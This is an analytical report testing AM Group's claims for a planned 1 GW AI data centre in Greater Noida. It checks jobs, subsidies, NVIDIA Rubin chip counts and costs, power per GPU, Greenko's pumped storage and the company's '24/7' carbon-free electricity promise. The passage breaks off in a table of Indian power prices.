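Less than two weeks after Davos, India's national budget proposed a tax exemption for foreign cloud companies, which are potential customers of AM Group. Foreign companies can owe Indian tax on income from activities in the country, which gives cloud companies a reason to keep their computers elsewhere. The exemption would cover their income from global operations that run through Indian data centres, according to the government press office PIB. It would start on 1 April 2026 if Parliament passed the Finance Bill, and last until 31 March 2047, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*.

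Under the February proposal, the government has to notify each company that benefits, according to India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer*, and the company has to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, according to Business Today's *Why Union Budget 2026's data centre tax holiday could redraw India's digital* (2026). The budget also included a "safe harbour" of 15% on costs, a profit margin that the tax authorities would accept without dispute when a foreign company buys data centre services from its Indian affiliate.

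As an Indian company, AM Group would still pay tax on its own profits. It would benefit indirectly if the tax holiday persuaded an American cloud company to rent space in India. But the holiday applies in every Indian state, and the safe harbour makes it easier for foreign companies to build through their own subsidiaries, so neither measure gives them a particular reason to choose Greater Noida.

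### "Thousands of high-skilled jobs"

AM Group said its project would "generate thousands of high-skilled jobs in the region". It gave no number and did not separate the people who would build the centre from those who would run it. Official forecasts for other Indian data centres allow a rough test:

| Forecast | Type of job | Number | Scaled to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh's 2026 policy, 2 GW | Permanent, direct | 7,500 | 3,750 |
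| Uttar Pradesh's 2026 policy, 2 GW | Construction | Nearly 50,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| AM AI Factory, Visakhapatnam, 512 MW | Not specified | Up to 1,000 | Up to about 1,950 |
| Google, Visakhapatnam, about 1 GW | Direct | About 6,000 | About 6,000 |

The first two figures come from Indian Infrastructure's report on the cabinet decision, and the third from a government order that Business Standard covered. The Google figure is less well sourced. It comes from a Particle News summary, *Andhra Pradesh approves 22002 crore incentives*, which attributed both it and another 30,000 indirect jobs at suppliers and other businesses to "officials and reports".

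The promise of "thousands of jobs" is believable, with perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 permanent posts and many more during construction. The claim that these jobs will be "high-skilled" is harder to accept, because a data centre's permanent staff includes guards, cleaners and maintenance workers as well as engineers. With only 2,000 permanent posts, nearly every one would have to be highly skilled for the promise to hold. Even 3,750 posts would mean one for every $6.7 million invested.

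Forecasts that include indirect jobs vary too much to be useful. For the same Google project, Convergence Now's *Google to Build Asia's Biggest 1 GW Data Hub in Visakhapatnam* cited a projection of 188,220 direct and indirect jobs a year, about five times the total in the news summary. Construction World's *UP to develop 4 data centre parks under Data Center Policy 2021* reported that officials in Uttar Pradesh expected four earlier parks costing 15,950 crore to employ about 4,000 people "directly or indirectly". Applying that ratio to AM Group's budget gives 57,000 jobs, but much of the budget would go on chips, and paying more for a chip does not create more work in Greater Noida.

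### Whether the subsidies are worth it

Supporters see data centres as the base for a wider industry. In *Beyond IT parks*, an opinion article in The Pioneer, Sharma (2026) called digital infrastructure a prerequisite for growth and praised the state for planning robotics and AI parks that would use the new computing power. He also welcomed the larger incentives for the state's poorer regions, but AM Group's project would be in the already prosperous belt around Noida. A local cluster may not form, because software companies can rent computing power from almost anywhere.

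Competition between states is a better argument for a special package. Gujarat offers subsidies for capital, interest and electricity under a policy that aims for 7.5 GW, as IANS's *Gujarat notifies data centre policy to build 7.5 GW green AI capacity* (2026) reported. Maharashtra subsidises qualifying projects by one rupee per unit of electricity for ten years, according to the International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India*. A centre drawing a full gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion units, so without a cap that subsidy would come to 876 crore rupees a year. Uttar Pradesh's standard offer looks very small beside it, and AM Group would have good reason to press for more.

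Google's agreement with Andhra Pradesh suggests what such a package could cost. ETV Bharat reported that the state capped its support at Rs 22,000 crore. The project involves more than 1,000 MW and Rs 87,520 crore of investment, according to The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). The cap is a quarter of that investment, or about Rs 3.7 crore ($400,000) for each of the 6,000 direct jobs. If Uttar Pradesh gave AM Group the same amount for 3,750 permanent jobs, it would pay about Rs 5.9 crore ($650,000) per job.

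A state could still gain if the project brought in enough tax and would not have come otherwise. It is hard to check whether a project would have come anyway, and companies have an incentive to say they need the money. AM Group signed its memorandum when the old policy was at or near its end and the new one did not yet exist. It may have expected the new policy to be generous, but it announced a $25 billion project without knowing the terms.

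## What 500,000 chips and $25 billion would buy

In January AM Group gave figures of 1 GW, about 500,000 chips and about $25 billion for the data centre. That is about 2 kilowatts (kW) and $50,000 per chip. This power and money must cover the building, the cooling and everything else as well as the chip itself.

Averages of 2 kW and $50,000 per chip are too low for the chips AM Group has since ordered. Rubin is the current model from NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. One Rubin GPU can draw 2.3 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. NVIDIA plans to charge $55,000 for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. AM Group therefore could not buy 500,000 Rubin GPUs and keep to both $25 billion and 1 gigawatt.

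### Inside an AI data centre

AI companies now mostly buy GPUs by the rack, a tall cabinet of equipment that works as one large computer. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), which prepare data and coordinate the work. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package, because the chip would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Fast links inside the rack let all 72 GPUs share an AI model that is too large for any one of them. Philpot, in *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports that a full rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and has 1.3 million components. Liquid flowing through the rack carries away the heat.

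A large site has thousands of these racks, plus storage machines and the switches and cables that connect them all. The rest is heavy industrial equipment: substations, transformers and backup power supplies for electricity, and pumps, pipes and coolers to remove heat.

All of this takes power as well as money. The research group Epoch AI estimated the overheads at full load for NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, called Blackwell. The servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them, the network and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of 1.14, and a PUE of 1.4 covers the rest of the site:

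$$1.53 \times 1.14 \times 1.4 \approx 2.44$$

So a GPU rated at 1 kW needs about 2.4 kW at the site's grid connection. NVIDIA describes a similar pattern in its example of a 100 MW site. Facility overhead takes 20 MW, losses in the racks take 10 MW, and failures, restarts and pauses to save work waste another 10 MW, leaving 60 MW for useful AI computing.

### How the cost divides

Computing equipment typically accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The other $14 billion pays for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land.

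Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of these racks, has a higher estimate for Rubin. Its chairman, Young Liu, estimated that a gigawatt would cost up to $47 billion, with up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would cost $32.4 billion, or 69% of the total, almost the same share as in Epoch AI's estimate. The research firm Bernstein also estimated $9.1 million a rack, Zafar reported in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The two rack estimates are so close that one may be based on the other.

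Morgan Stanley's figure for the largest cloud companies was lower, at $7.8 million per rack, and Tom's Hardware broke it down by component. At $55,000 each, the 72 GPUs cost about $4 million, half the price of the rack. The 36 CPUs add $180,000. Memory accounts for about a quarter of the total, or nearly $2 million, though NVIDIA's GPU price may already include some of it. That leaves at least $1.7 million for networking, power supplies, cooling parts and assembly.

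Morgan Stanley put a rack of the later Blackwell chips, the GB300, at about $4 million, so a rack of the new generation costs almost twice as much. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which drew on purchase orders from 2026, put the GB300 rack higher, at about $5 million. Prices have risen partly because of memory. Bernstein expects the kind inside the GPU package to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, which would be about $15,000 for each Rubin GPU.

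### Two kilowatts per chip

AM Group's sister company AM Intelligence has published enough about its own orders to test the January chip count. In August 2026 it ordered 9,000 Rubin GPUs for a 30 MW site in Hyderabad, according to Entrepreneur India's *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia’s First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters* (2026). By October, AM Intelligence (2026) had raised its orders to about 29,000 GPUs in nearly 100 MW:

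$$\frac{30 \text{ MW}}{9{,}000} \approx 3.3 \text{ kW} \qquad \frac{100 \text{ MW}}{29{,}000} \approx 3.4 \text{ kW}$$

At that rate, a gigawatt would hold 290,000 to 300,000 GPUs, about 40% fewer than AM Group announced. Other plans and estimates for Rubin also fall short of 500,000:

| Basis | Power per GPU | GPUs in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| AM Group's January figures | 2.0 kW | 500,000 |
| NVIDIA's best case for Rubin | 2.5 kW | 400,000 |
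| AM Intelligence, August order | 3.3 kW | 300,000 |
| AM Intelligence, all orders by October | 3.4 kW | 290,000 |
| Foxconn's estimate | 3.9 kW | 256,000 |
| A planned Japanese national centre | 5.1 kW | 196,000 |

The best case depends on software that moves unused power between racks, so that a site can hold more GPUs than it could run at full power at the same time. NVIDIA estimates that the software and a more efficient site design would fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply, though it was still testing this on Rubin. Without the extra 40%, NVIDIA's figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt falls to about 286, or 3.5 kW each, which is very close to what AM Intelligence is planning.

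The Japanese figure comes from NVIDIA's (2026) announcement of a 140 MW centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. The figure is probably high because the developers expect to expand, so some of the 140 MW may be for chips they have not ordered yet.

Even 300,000 GPUs would be a lot for India. In August 2026 the data centre company Yotta planned to order 50,000 Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, a purchase that *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (Business Standard, 2026) called the country's largest AI chip deal. AM Group's 500,000 chips would be more than five times that total.

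### Nine thousand GPUs, not 9,000 racks

Some reports made the August order look far larger than it was. Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026), described the order as 9,000 rack-scale "systems". A reader could easily take this to mean 9,000 racks, or 648,000 GPUs, more than the whole Uttar Pradesh project would have.

The power supply rules this out. For planning purposes, NVIDIA rates a Rubin rack at 227 kW on its highest setting:

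$$9{,}000 \text{ racks} \times 227 \text{ kW} \approx 2{,}040 \text{ MW} \qquad \frac{9{,}000 \text{ GPUs}}{72} \times 227 \text{ kW} \approx 28 \text{ MW}$$

Only the second result fits a 30 MW site, and it equals exactly 125 full racks. The site's advertised speed is also consistent with it. Entrepreneur India reported about 450 exaflops (450 billion billion calculations a second), which is 9,000 times NVIDIA's rating for one GPU.

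By this calculation, the racks would use 28 of the 30 MW, leaving little for cooling, so AM Intelligence's 30 MW figure is probably the IT load. It could be total power if the company plans to run the GPUs at a lower power setting, which Philpot put at about 190 kW a rack.

### What could close the gap

AM Group may have been thinking of Blackwell, the newest generation that customers could buy in January. NVIDIA gives 125 kW as the power that operators normally set aside for a rack of 72 early Blackwell GPUs, the GB200. Adding Epoch AI's allowance for the network gives almost exactly 2 kW of IT load per GPU:

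$$\frac{125 \text{ kW}}{72} \times 1.14 \approx 1.98 \text{ kW}$$

A gigawatt of IT load would then support about 505,000 GPUs, so the January count was reasonable for chips of that time. But if the gigawatt also had to cover cooling and electrical losses, it would support only about 360,000.

The other good fit comes from counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Each Rubin GPU contains two large processor dies that work as one. NVIDIA has named the same 72-GPU rack by both counts, first as "NVL144" and later as NVL72, according to an editor's note on its blog. Foxconn's 3,557 racks would contain about 512,000 dies, also very close to 500,000.

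Both readings are guesses. Blackwell seems a little more likely, because most people count whole GPUs and AM Intelligence did so in its own orders. Other ways of counting don't work. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own chips and memory chips in a Rubin rack, so 500,000 would fill fewer than 400 racks and use less than a tenth of the gigawatt. NVIDIA also sells a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with a CPU, but 500,000 of those would contain a million GPUs.

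AM Group could also choose lower-power chips from another company. In March 2026 it brought in OXMIQ Labs, a GPU design company founded by the chip engineer Raja Koduri, to advise on the Uttar Pradesh hub (OXMIQ Labs, 2026). The announcement covered advice on the data centre and its systems but included no order for OXMIQ chips. Every order AM Intelligence has announced since then is for NVIDIA chips.

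Running Rubin GPUs at reduced power is another possibility. In a test on one AI model, NVIDIA cut the power it set aside for a Rubin rack to 101 kW without losing output. At that level, the racks for 500,000 GPUs would need about 700 MW. But the test covered inference (running a finished model), and training usually takes more power. NVIDIA's plan for a full site still allows 2.5 kW per GPU, so AM Group could not safely design a data centre around the test result.

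Waiting for newer chips would widen the gap. The centre is due to open in 2028, and NVIDIA's next rack, which should arrive in late 2027, will hold 144 GPUs and draw 600 kW, according to Philpot. That is about 4.2 kW per GPU, so a gigawatt could power at most 240,000.

However, fewer chips would not necessarily mean less computing. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU is five times as fast as a Blackwell GPU at inference, so a 1-gigawatt centre with 300,000 Rubin GPUs would have three times the peak inference speed of one with 500,000 Blackwell GPUs. AM Group promised only a number of chips, not an amount of computing, so it could fall short of that number and still build a more powerful centre than it had in mind.

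### The cost per megawatt

The $25 billion cost is harder to explain. For 1 GW, it works out to $25 million per megawatt, but companies connected or possibly connected with AM Group have since announced projects at anything from about $7 million to $67 million per megawatt.

Part of the spread comes from a misunderstanding. Bloomberg described the August order as part of an "$8-billion plan to set up 1-gigawatt of computing capacity", which would be $8 million per megawatt. But in the company's announcement, as Entrepreneur India carried it, the "more than" $8 billion was for the first 200 MW of AM Intelligence's long-term goal of 1 GW in several countries. The correct figure is therefore at least $40 million per megawatt. The lower figure is implausible for a site full of Rubin racks, since the racks alone would cost more than $30 million per megawatt.

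By October the group's costs per megawatt were higher again. AM Intelligence had committed $6 billion to its first 100 MW, or $60 million per megawatt, and expected to spend more than $20 billion on another 300 MW, or about $67 million per megawatt.

At the other extreme is AM AI Factory's data centre in Visakhapatnam. Business Standard reported an investment of 31,387 crore rupees for 512 MW, or about 61 crore per megawatt. At the January exchange rate of 90.97 rupees to the dollar, the project would cost $3.45 billion:

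$$\frac{313.87 \text{ billion rupees}}{90.97 \times 512 \text{ MW}} \approx \$6.7 \text{ million per MW}$$

If the rupee had lost a tenth of its value by the time the state gave its approval in August, the result would be $6.1 million. Either figure is far below the price of the chips, so the difference does not matter here.

Most of the independent estimates are between these extremes. In late 2025 Bernstein put a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity at about $35 billion, while NVIDIA had given investors a range of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought NVIDIA was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also has an interest in telling investors that each gigawatt brings in a lot of money.

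The last column of this table is inferred from rack and building prices, except for the estimates by Bernstein, Epoch AI and Foxconn, which include both.

| Plan or estimate | Cost per MW | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| AM AI Factory, Visakhapatnam, 512 MW | About $6–7 million | Building, power and cooling, without chips |
| AM Group, Uttar Pradesh, 1 GW | $25 million | Building and some of the chips |
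| Bernstein's estimate, Blackwell | $35 million | Chips and building |
| AM Intelligence in August, first 200 MW | Over $40 million | Chips and little else |
| Epoch AI, per MW of server power | $44 million | Chips and building |
| Foxconn, Rubin | Up to $47 million | Chips and building |
| AM Intelligence in October, first 100 MW | $60 million | Chips, building and other costs |
| AM Intelligence in October, next 300 MW | About $67 million | Chips, building and other costs |

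The Visakhapatnam figure is the easiest to classify, because it seems to exclude the computing equipment. It is about half of Epoch AI's $14 million for everything else, and construction is generally cheaper in India. The owner would presumably buy the chips separately or rent the space to customers who bring their own.

At about 300 GPUs per megawatt, AM Intelligence's racks would cost roughly $32 million to $38 million per megawatt, depending on whether Morgan Stanley's or Bernstein's price is right. The August figure would leave only a few million dollars per megawatt for the building, so the company may have planned to rent one or count it separately. The October figure would leave more than $20 million per megawatt, which should be enough for a building, the network and storage. The October figure is still well above the independent estimates. A small buyer may pay more per rack than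 the cloud companies in Morgan Stanley's estimate, and the total could also include taxes or borrowing costs. AM Intelligence has not published a breakdown.

The Uttar Pradesh figure doesn't fit either group. It is too high for a building without chips and too low for a full one. AM Group mentioned the 500,000 chips and the investment together in its January release, which suggests that it meant the money to cover them. It may have mixed two ways of measuring a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $44 billion is for a gigawatt of server power. Spread over total power, using the same overheads as before, the cost is much lower:

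$$\frac{\$44 \text{ billion}}{1.14 \times 1.4} \approx \$27.6 \text{ billion per GW}$$

This is only about 10% more than AM Group's budget. The January budget is therefore roughly right for a data centre that draws a gigawatt in total, but the chip count is right for one with a gigawatt of IT load, so the two figures would not fit the same building even at Blackwell prices.

### What $25 billion would pay for

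The budget would not cover 500,000 Rubin GPUs under any of these estimates. The GPUs alone would cost $27.5 billion at $55,000 each. In complete racks they would cost between $54 billion and $63 billion, and the racks could draw almost 1.6 GW. Here is what AM Group could get instead:

| Way of spending $25 billion | Capacity | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A complete centre at AM Intelligence's October prices | 375–415 MW | 110,000–120,000 |
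| A complete centre at Foxconn's price | About 530 MW | About 136,000 |
| A 1 GW building at the Visakhapatnam price, with the rest spent on racks | 1 GW, about half of it in use | At most 145,000–170,000 |
| Racks alone, without a building | None | 200,000–230,000 |

At the group's latest prices, $25 billion would pay for a little more than the project's first 350 MW, and the full gigawatt would cost $60–67 billion. On Foxconn's estimate, the full gigawatt would cost $47 billion, still nearly twice the budget.

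Yotta (2026) said in February 2026 that it would install 20,736 of the later Blackwell GPUs, mainly at its Greater Noida campus, for a little over $2 billion, or about $96,000 per GPU. This is less than half of what AM Intelligence is paying for each Rubin GPU, partly because the chips are older and Yotta is using its existing data centres. Even at Yotta's price, 500,000 GPUs would cost $48 billion.

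AM Group could build the full gigawatt for $25 billion if customers supplied many of the chips. The building and its equipment would cost about $7 billion at the Visakhapatnam price, or $14 billion at Epoch AI's American price. The group could use the remaining money to buy chips for part of the site and rent out the rest of the space. Most of the computers might then belong to other companies, and the total investment by all the companies involved would be far more than $25 billion.

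On NVIDIA's peak figures, the smaller centre's 110,000 to 120,000 Rubin GPUs would be slightly faster at inference than 500,000 early Blackwell GPUs, and about 80% as fast at training. If AM Group was thinking of Blackwell in January, its budget could still buy roughly the computing power it had in mind, at a site less than half the size.

None of these sums includes replacing the chips, which lose value much faster than the building does. Foxconn estimated that the hardware would lose about six times as much value each year as an electricity bill of $1.3 billion, a rate that would write off $32.4 billion of racks in about four years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, rising to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. If AM Group opened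 its first phase in 2028 and the chips lasted four years, it would have to start replacing them in 2032, two years after the planned completion of the full gigawatt.

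## Supplying electricity and cooling

AM Group promised carbon-free electricity for the Greater Noida centre at every hour. Wind and sunlight suit a data centre badly, because the computers use almost as much power at midnight as at noon. A constant load of 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year:

$$1 \text{ GW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} = 8{,}760 \text{ GWh} = 8.76 \text{ TWh}$$

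If the gigawatt is IT load, the site needs additional power for cooling and electrical losses. At the illustrative PUE of 1.4, it would use 12.3 TWh a year. Actual use would be somewhat lower in both cases, since chips do not always run at full power.

### How much wind, sun and storage

A wind or solar plant reaches its rated power only in strong wind or bright sun. Its load factor is its average output as a share of that rating. Greenko's plants, which include hydropower, have had an average load factor of 23–25%, according to CARE Ratings' *Greenko AP01 IREP Wind Private Limited* (2026), a credit assessment of a Greenko subsidiary.

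At 25%, plants rated at 4 GW would generate as much in a year as a 1 GW load uses. But storage loses about a fifth of the electricity that passes through it. If half the centre's supply came out of storage, the group would need:

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5/0.8}{0.25} = 4.5 \text{ GW}$$

Indian developers oversize their plants in this way. Renewable Watch's *REMCL announces results of its 1 GW RTC renewable energy auction* (2025) reported that Indian Railways' energy company awarded contracts for 1 GW of round-the-clock renewable power in November 2025, including 140 MW to the developer Ayana. According to the rating agency ICRA, a 140 MW railway contract is backed by 450 MW of installed capacity, or 3.2 GW for every gigawatt. New plants on good sites can exceed 25%, and such contracts usually allow some shortfall.

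Other data centre plans include less renewable power relative to their load. The energy company CleanMax signed a memorandum in November 2026 for 3 GW of renewables and 1 GW of pumped storage to power a 2 GW "compute factory" in Andhra Pradesh, according to India Education Diary's *CleanMax Signs MoU with Andhra Pradesh to Invest ~₹50,000 crore* (2026). At a 25% load factor, those renewables would average 750 MW, less than 40% of the factory's full load.

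The amount of storage needed depends on how long wind and solar output can stay low. If solar plants powered the centre by day and storage powered it for the other 14 hours, storage would have to supply 14 GWh a night. If still, cloudy weather cut wind and solar output to a third of normal for three days, storage would have to supply the missing 48 GWh, with little spare power to recharge it.

| Requirement | 1 GW in total | 1 GW of IT load at a PUE of 1.4 |
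|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 8.76 TWh | 12.3 TWh |
| Wind and solar plants | 4.5 GW | 6.3 GW |
| Storage for one night | 14 GWh | 20 GWh |
| Storage for three days at a third of normal output | 48 GWh | 67 GWh |

Wind at night would reduce the 14 GWh, and plants in several states would rarely all fail at once. These figures are rough, and a proper design would need years of hourly weather data for the actual sites.

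### How pumped storage works

A pumped storage plant moves water between two reservoirs, one well above the other. In many plants the same machines work as pumps on the way up and as turbines on the way down. The electricity that comes back is:

$$E = m \times g \times h \times \eta$$

Here *m* is the mass of the water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), *h* is the height through which the water falls, and *η* is the share of the energy that the turbines and generators turn into electricity.

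Greenko's plant at Pinnapuram, in Andhra Pradesh, makes a good example. Greenko (2024) described it in an application for a UN carbon credit scheme. Each reservoir holds 1.30 thousand million cubic feet, or about 36.8 million cubic metres, and the water falls 122.33 metres. With an assumed 10% loss:

$$3.68 \times 10^{10} \text{ kg} \times 9.81 \times 122.33 \times 0.9 \approx 4.0 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules} \approx 11 \text{ GWh}$$

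This agrees with the "over 11,000 MWh" in Power Line's *Greenko* (2026). The plant would run for about 6.6 hours at its full 1,680 MW.

Refilling the upper reservoir takes more energy than the plant gives back. The pumps work against a slightly greater height, 128.33 metres, and lose perhaps another 10%, so they would use about 14.3 GWh for the plant to deliver 11 GWh, a return of 77%. *Madhya Pradesh's ₹11,500 Crore Gandhi Sagar Pumped Hydro Project* (Sharma, 2026) gives a return of about 80% for Greenko's next plant, at Gandhi Sagar in Madhya Pradesh.

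### Greenko's plants and the 100 GWh goal

India's Central Electricity Authority (CEA) tracks every large pumped storage project in the country. The table combines CEA's *Status of Pumped Storage Development in India* (June 2026) with published costs and later reports on Gandhi Sagar.

| Greenko plant | Power | Storage | Cost in crore rupees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnapuram, Andhra Pradesh | 1,680 MW | 11 GWh, 6.6 hours | 5,468 | Operating |
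| Gandhi Sagar, Madhya Pradesh | 1,920 MW | 10.3 GWh, 5.4 hours | About 11,500 | First of nine units running; the rest due by June 2027 |
| Saundatti, Karnataka | 1,600 MW | About 10 GWh if it runs for six hours | – | Under construction, due December 2027 |
| Ukai, Gujarat | 1,600 MW | – | – | Survey stage, 2029-30 |
| Nayagaon, Maharashtra | 2,000 MW | – | – | Survey stage, 2029-30 |
| AS-01, Assam | 900 MW | – | 5,850 | Survey stage, January 2030 |
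| Shahpur, Rajasthan | 1,800 MW | – | – | Survey stage, 2030-31 |
| UP01, Uttar Pradesh | 3,000 MW | – | – | Survey stage, 2030-31 |
| Sukhpura, Rajasthan | 2,560 MW | – | – | Survey stage, 2032-33 |

Pinnapuram makes up almost a quarter of India's pumped storage capacity. Andhra Jyothy's *రోజుకు కోటి యూనిట్లు* (2026) reported on 1 December that the project was generating more than 10 GWh a day, which is close to one full discharge if the figure is for the storage plant alone. The chief minister of Madhya Pradesh inaugurated the first Gandhi Sagar unit on 18 November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *MP CM Mohan Yadav Inaugurates Unit Of ₹11,500 Crore Gandhi Sagar* (2026). In August, CEA's *List of Pumped storage Projects (above 25 MW)* (2026) still gave December 2026 as the official date for the whole plant, so the plant is running about six months late.

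The Pinnapuram cost comes from Power Peak Digest's *Greenko to commission Pinnapuram pumped hydro project by September* (2025). It works out at 3.3 crore per megawatt, compared with 6 crore at Gandhi Sagar, and may be an early estimate. Figures in Power Peak Digest's *Greenko’s new pumped storage projects in Assam, MP, Odisha* imply that the planned Assam plant would cost 6.5 crore per megawatt. That article also describes a January 2025 memorandum for a 1,200 MW Greenko plant in Odisha, but seventeen months later CEA listed no Greenko project in that state.

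Greenko wants about 100 GWh of storage by the end of the decade, according to Power Line, though the World Economic Forum's *Greenko Group* gives the target date as 2027. The plants now operating or under construction would hold about 31 GWh when Saundatti opens. If the surveyed plants run for six hours each, CEA's dates put the total at about 58 GWh by March 2030, and Greenko would not pass 100 GWh until Sukhpura opens in 2032-33. With eight hours each, the March 2030 total would still be only 67 GWh.

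Greenko's web page *Making Green Sustainable* gives a storage goal of 100 GWh "per day" and lists 20 GWh a day as already operating. Pinnapuram alone can't supply 20 GWh a day, because a full discharge and refill takes about 15 hours, too long for two cycles a day. Pinnapuram and Gandhi Sagar together will store about 21 GWh, so Greenko may have counted a plant that is mostly unfinished. Greenko also lists 20 GW of storage capacity under construction, while CEA counts 3.52 GW.

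### Who else has a claim on the storage

Much of the 31 GWh already has customers. Ayana has an arrangement for 6 GWh (Energy-Storage.news, *India’s Greenko, Ayana Renewable create 6,000MWh ‘template’*). Serentica, which supplies industrial companies, contracted for 1.5 GWh from plants in Andhra Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh (Energy-Storage.news, *India’s Greenko and Serentica in pumped hydro-enabled 1.5GWh renewable energy deal*). In July 2026 the Solar Energy Corporation of India (SECI), the government agency that auctions renewable power contracts, awarded Greenko 720 MW of eight-hour storage, or 5.76 GWh (SECI, *RfS for setting up of 1500 MW/12000 MWh Pumped Storage Plants*, 2026).

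Those three deals come to about 13 GWh. CARE Ratings also names the power company NTPC and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal as customers. AM Group expects to run its ammonia plant in Kakinada day and night on Greenko's wind, solar and storage too, according to Power Line.

The first 350 MW at Greater Noida would need about 5 GWh for a night, or 7 GWh including cooling. Greenko could probably supply that by 2028. The full gigawatt would take most or all of what remains of the 31 GWh, leaving little or nothing for other new customers. UP01, in Sonbhadra district, would be the best-placed addition because it is in the same state as the data centre, but Greenko had not obtained CEA's technical approval for it by June 2026. At Pinnapuram, the first units started a little over three years after the project received the same approval.

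Greenko had 9.4 GW of wind, solar and hydropower in March 2026, according to Power Line. CARE Ratings reports that most of Greenko's operating capacity is already committed to long-term buyers, many of them state electricity distributors. AM Group would therefore need new wind and solar plants as well as new storage.

### Getting the power to Greater Noida

Pinnapuram is about 1,400 km from the site, too far for a private line to be practical. The plants would instead feed power into India's national grid, the data centre would draw the same amount, and the grid operators would account for both in 15-minute blocks. Large consumers can buy power from distant generators this way under open access, which gives them the right to use the public grid for a charge.

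The operator of a data centre this large can apply through the Central Transmission Utility for a direct connection to the interstate network. Otherwise, the data centre connects to Uttar Pradesh's own network, and the operator pays for the use of both. The operator may also owe the local distributor a surcharge, because Indian distributors charge big customers more to keep prices low for farmers and households, and they lose that income when a big customer buys its power elsewhere. Roughly 3–4% of the power is lost in the interstate network.

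Whether a project avoids the interstate transmission charge depends partly on its timing. Pumped storage has a full waiver for 25 years, according to ANI's *India Builds 15,870 MW Pumped Storage for Renewable Energy* (2026). Under the rules as they stood in mid-2025, a storage project qualified if its developer awarded the construction work by June 2028. Wind and solar plants that started by June 2025 paid nothing, but the charge rose by a quarter of the full amount for each later year, and plants starting after June 2028 would pay all of it. Most of the new plants for AM Group's 2030 target would therefore get no waiver. The state's own discount on transmission charges would apply only to Uttar Pradesh's network, and only if AM Group secured one of the limited places.

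AM Group did not name a substation, a transmission line or a grid application in its January or February announcement. The grid connection would be a large project in itself. For comparison, Sharma reported that Gandhi Sagar sends its power to a 765/400 kilovolt substation about 60 km away. 765 kilovolts is the highest voltage class in India's alternating-current grid.

CARE Ratings reported that missing transmission lines had delayed 2.1 GW of Greenko's solar capacity in Andhra Pradesh. Its small wind plant at Pinnapuram was ready in December 2025 but could not deliver power because of problems with its line. A similar delay at Greater Noida would leave a finished building without electricity.

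### What "24/7" would have to mean

The "24/7 carbon-free energy solutions" in AM Group's January announcement, as quoted by Dey (2026), in *AM Group Signs MoU with UP Govt*, would have to pass an hourly test, not just a yearly one. An hourly measure gives credit only for carbon-free power that arrives when the centre needs it:

$$\text{hourly match} = \frac{\text{sum over all hours of the smaller of use and carbon-free supply}}{\text{total use}}$$

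As a simplified example, suppose a 1 GW centre has 4 GW of solar panels and no storage, and the panels produce 2 GW for 12 hours a day and nothing for the other 12. Over a year, the panels generate as much electricity as the centre uses, so the yearly match is 100%. The hourly match is only 50%, because half the solar power is surplus during the day and the centre relies all night on the grid, which in India is supplied mostly by coal plants.

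Storage raises the hourly figure only if the pumps run on carbon-free power. Greenko's application puts the non-renewable share of Pinnapuram's pumping power at under 5% in one place and 15% in another, and elsewhere describes the supply as entirely renewable. If storage with a 15% non-renewable share supplied half of a data centre's power, about 7.5% of the centre's electricity would not be carbon-free.

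Greenko designed Pinnapuram to supply the evening peak, from 19:00 to 24:00. A data centre would still need power from midnight until solar output rose in the morning. The plant could run for more hours at lower power, but this would leave less electricity for customers who want it in the evening.

The avoided emissions could also be counted twice. Greenko hoped to earn credits for about 2.2 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide a year at Pinnapuram. If it sold those credits and AM Group described the same electricity as carbon-free, the buyer and AM Group would both be claiming the same benefit.

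AM Group could support its "24/7" claim with contracts that name the power plants, meter readings for every 15-minute block, and proof that nobody had sold the same renewable certificates elsewhere. It would also have to say what happens when wind, sun and storage all fall short. The two announcements contain none of this, as one would expect before the centre is built, so "24/7" describes a goal until AM Group publishes such evidence.

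### Whether the power would be cheap

In its February announcement, AM Group promised carbon-free energy "at significantly below global rates", as Dey reported, but did not say what the global rate is. Recent Indian prices are a fair test of this promise. Indians call a kilowatt-hour a "unit".

| Supply | Rupees per unit |
|---|---|
| Indian Railways, 1 GW round the clock, November 2025 | 4.35 |
| Noida Power Company, 300 MW round the clock, November 2026 | From 4.43 |
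| Study of solar with batteries in Rajasthan | 5.15 |
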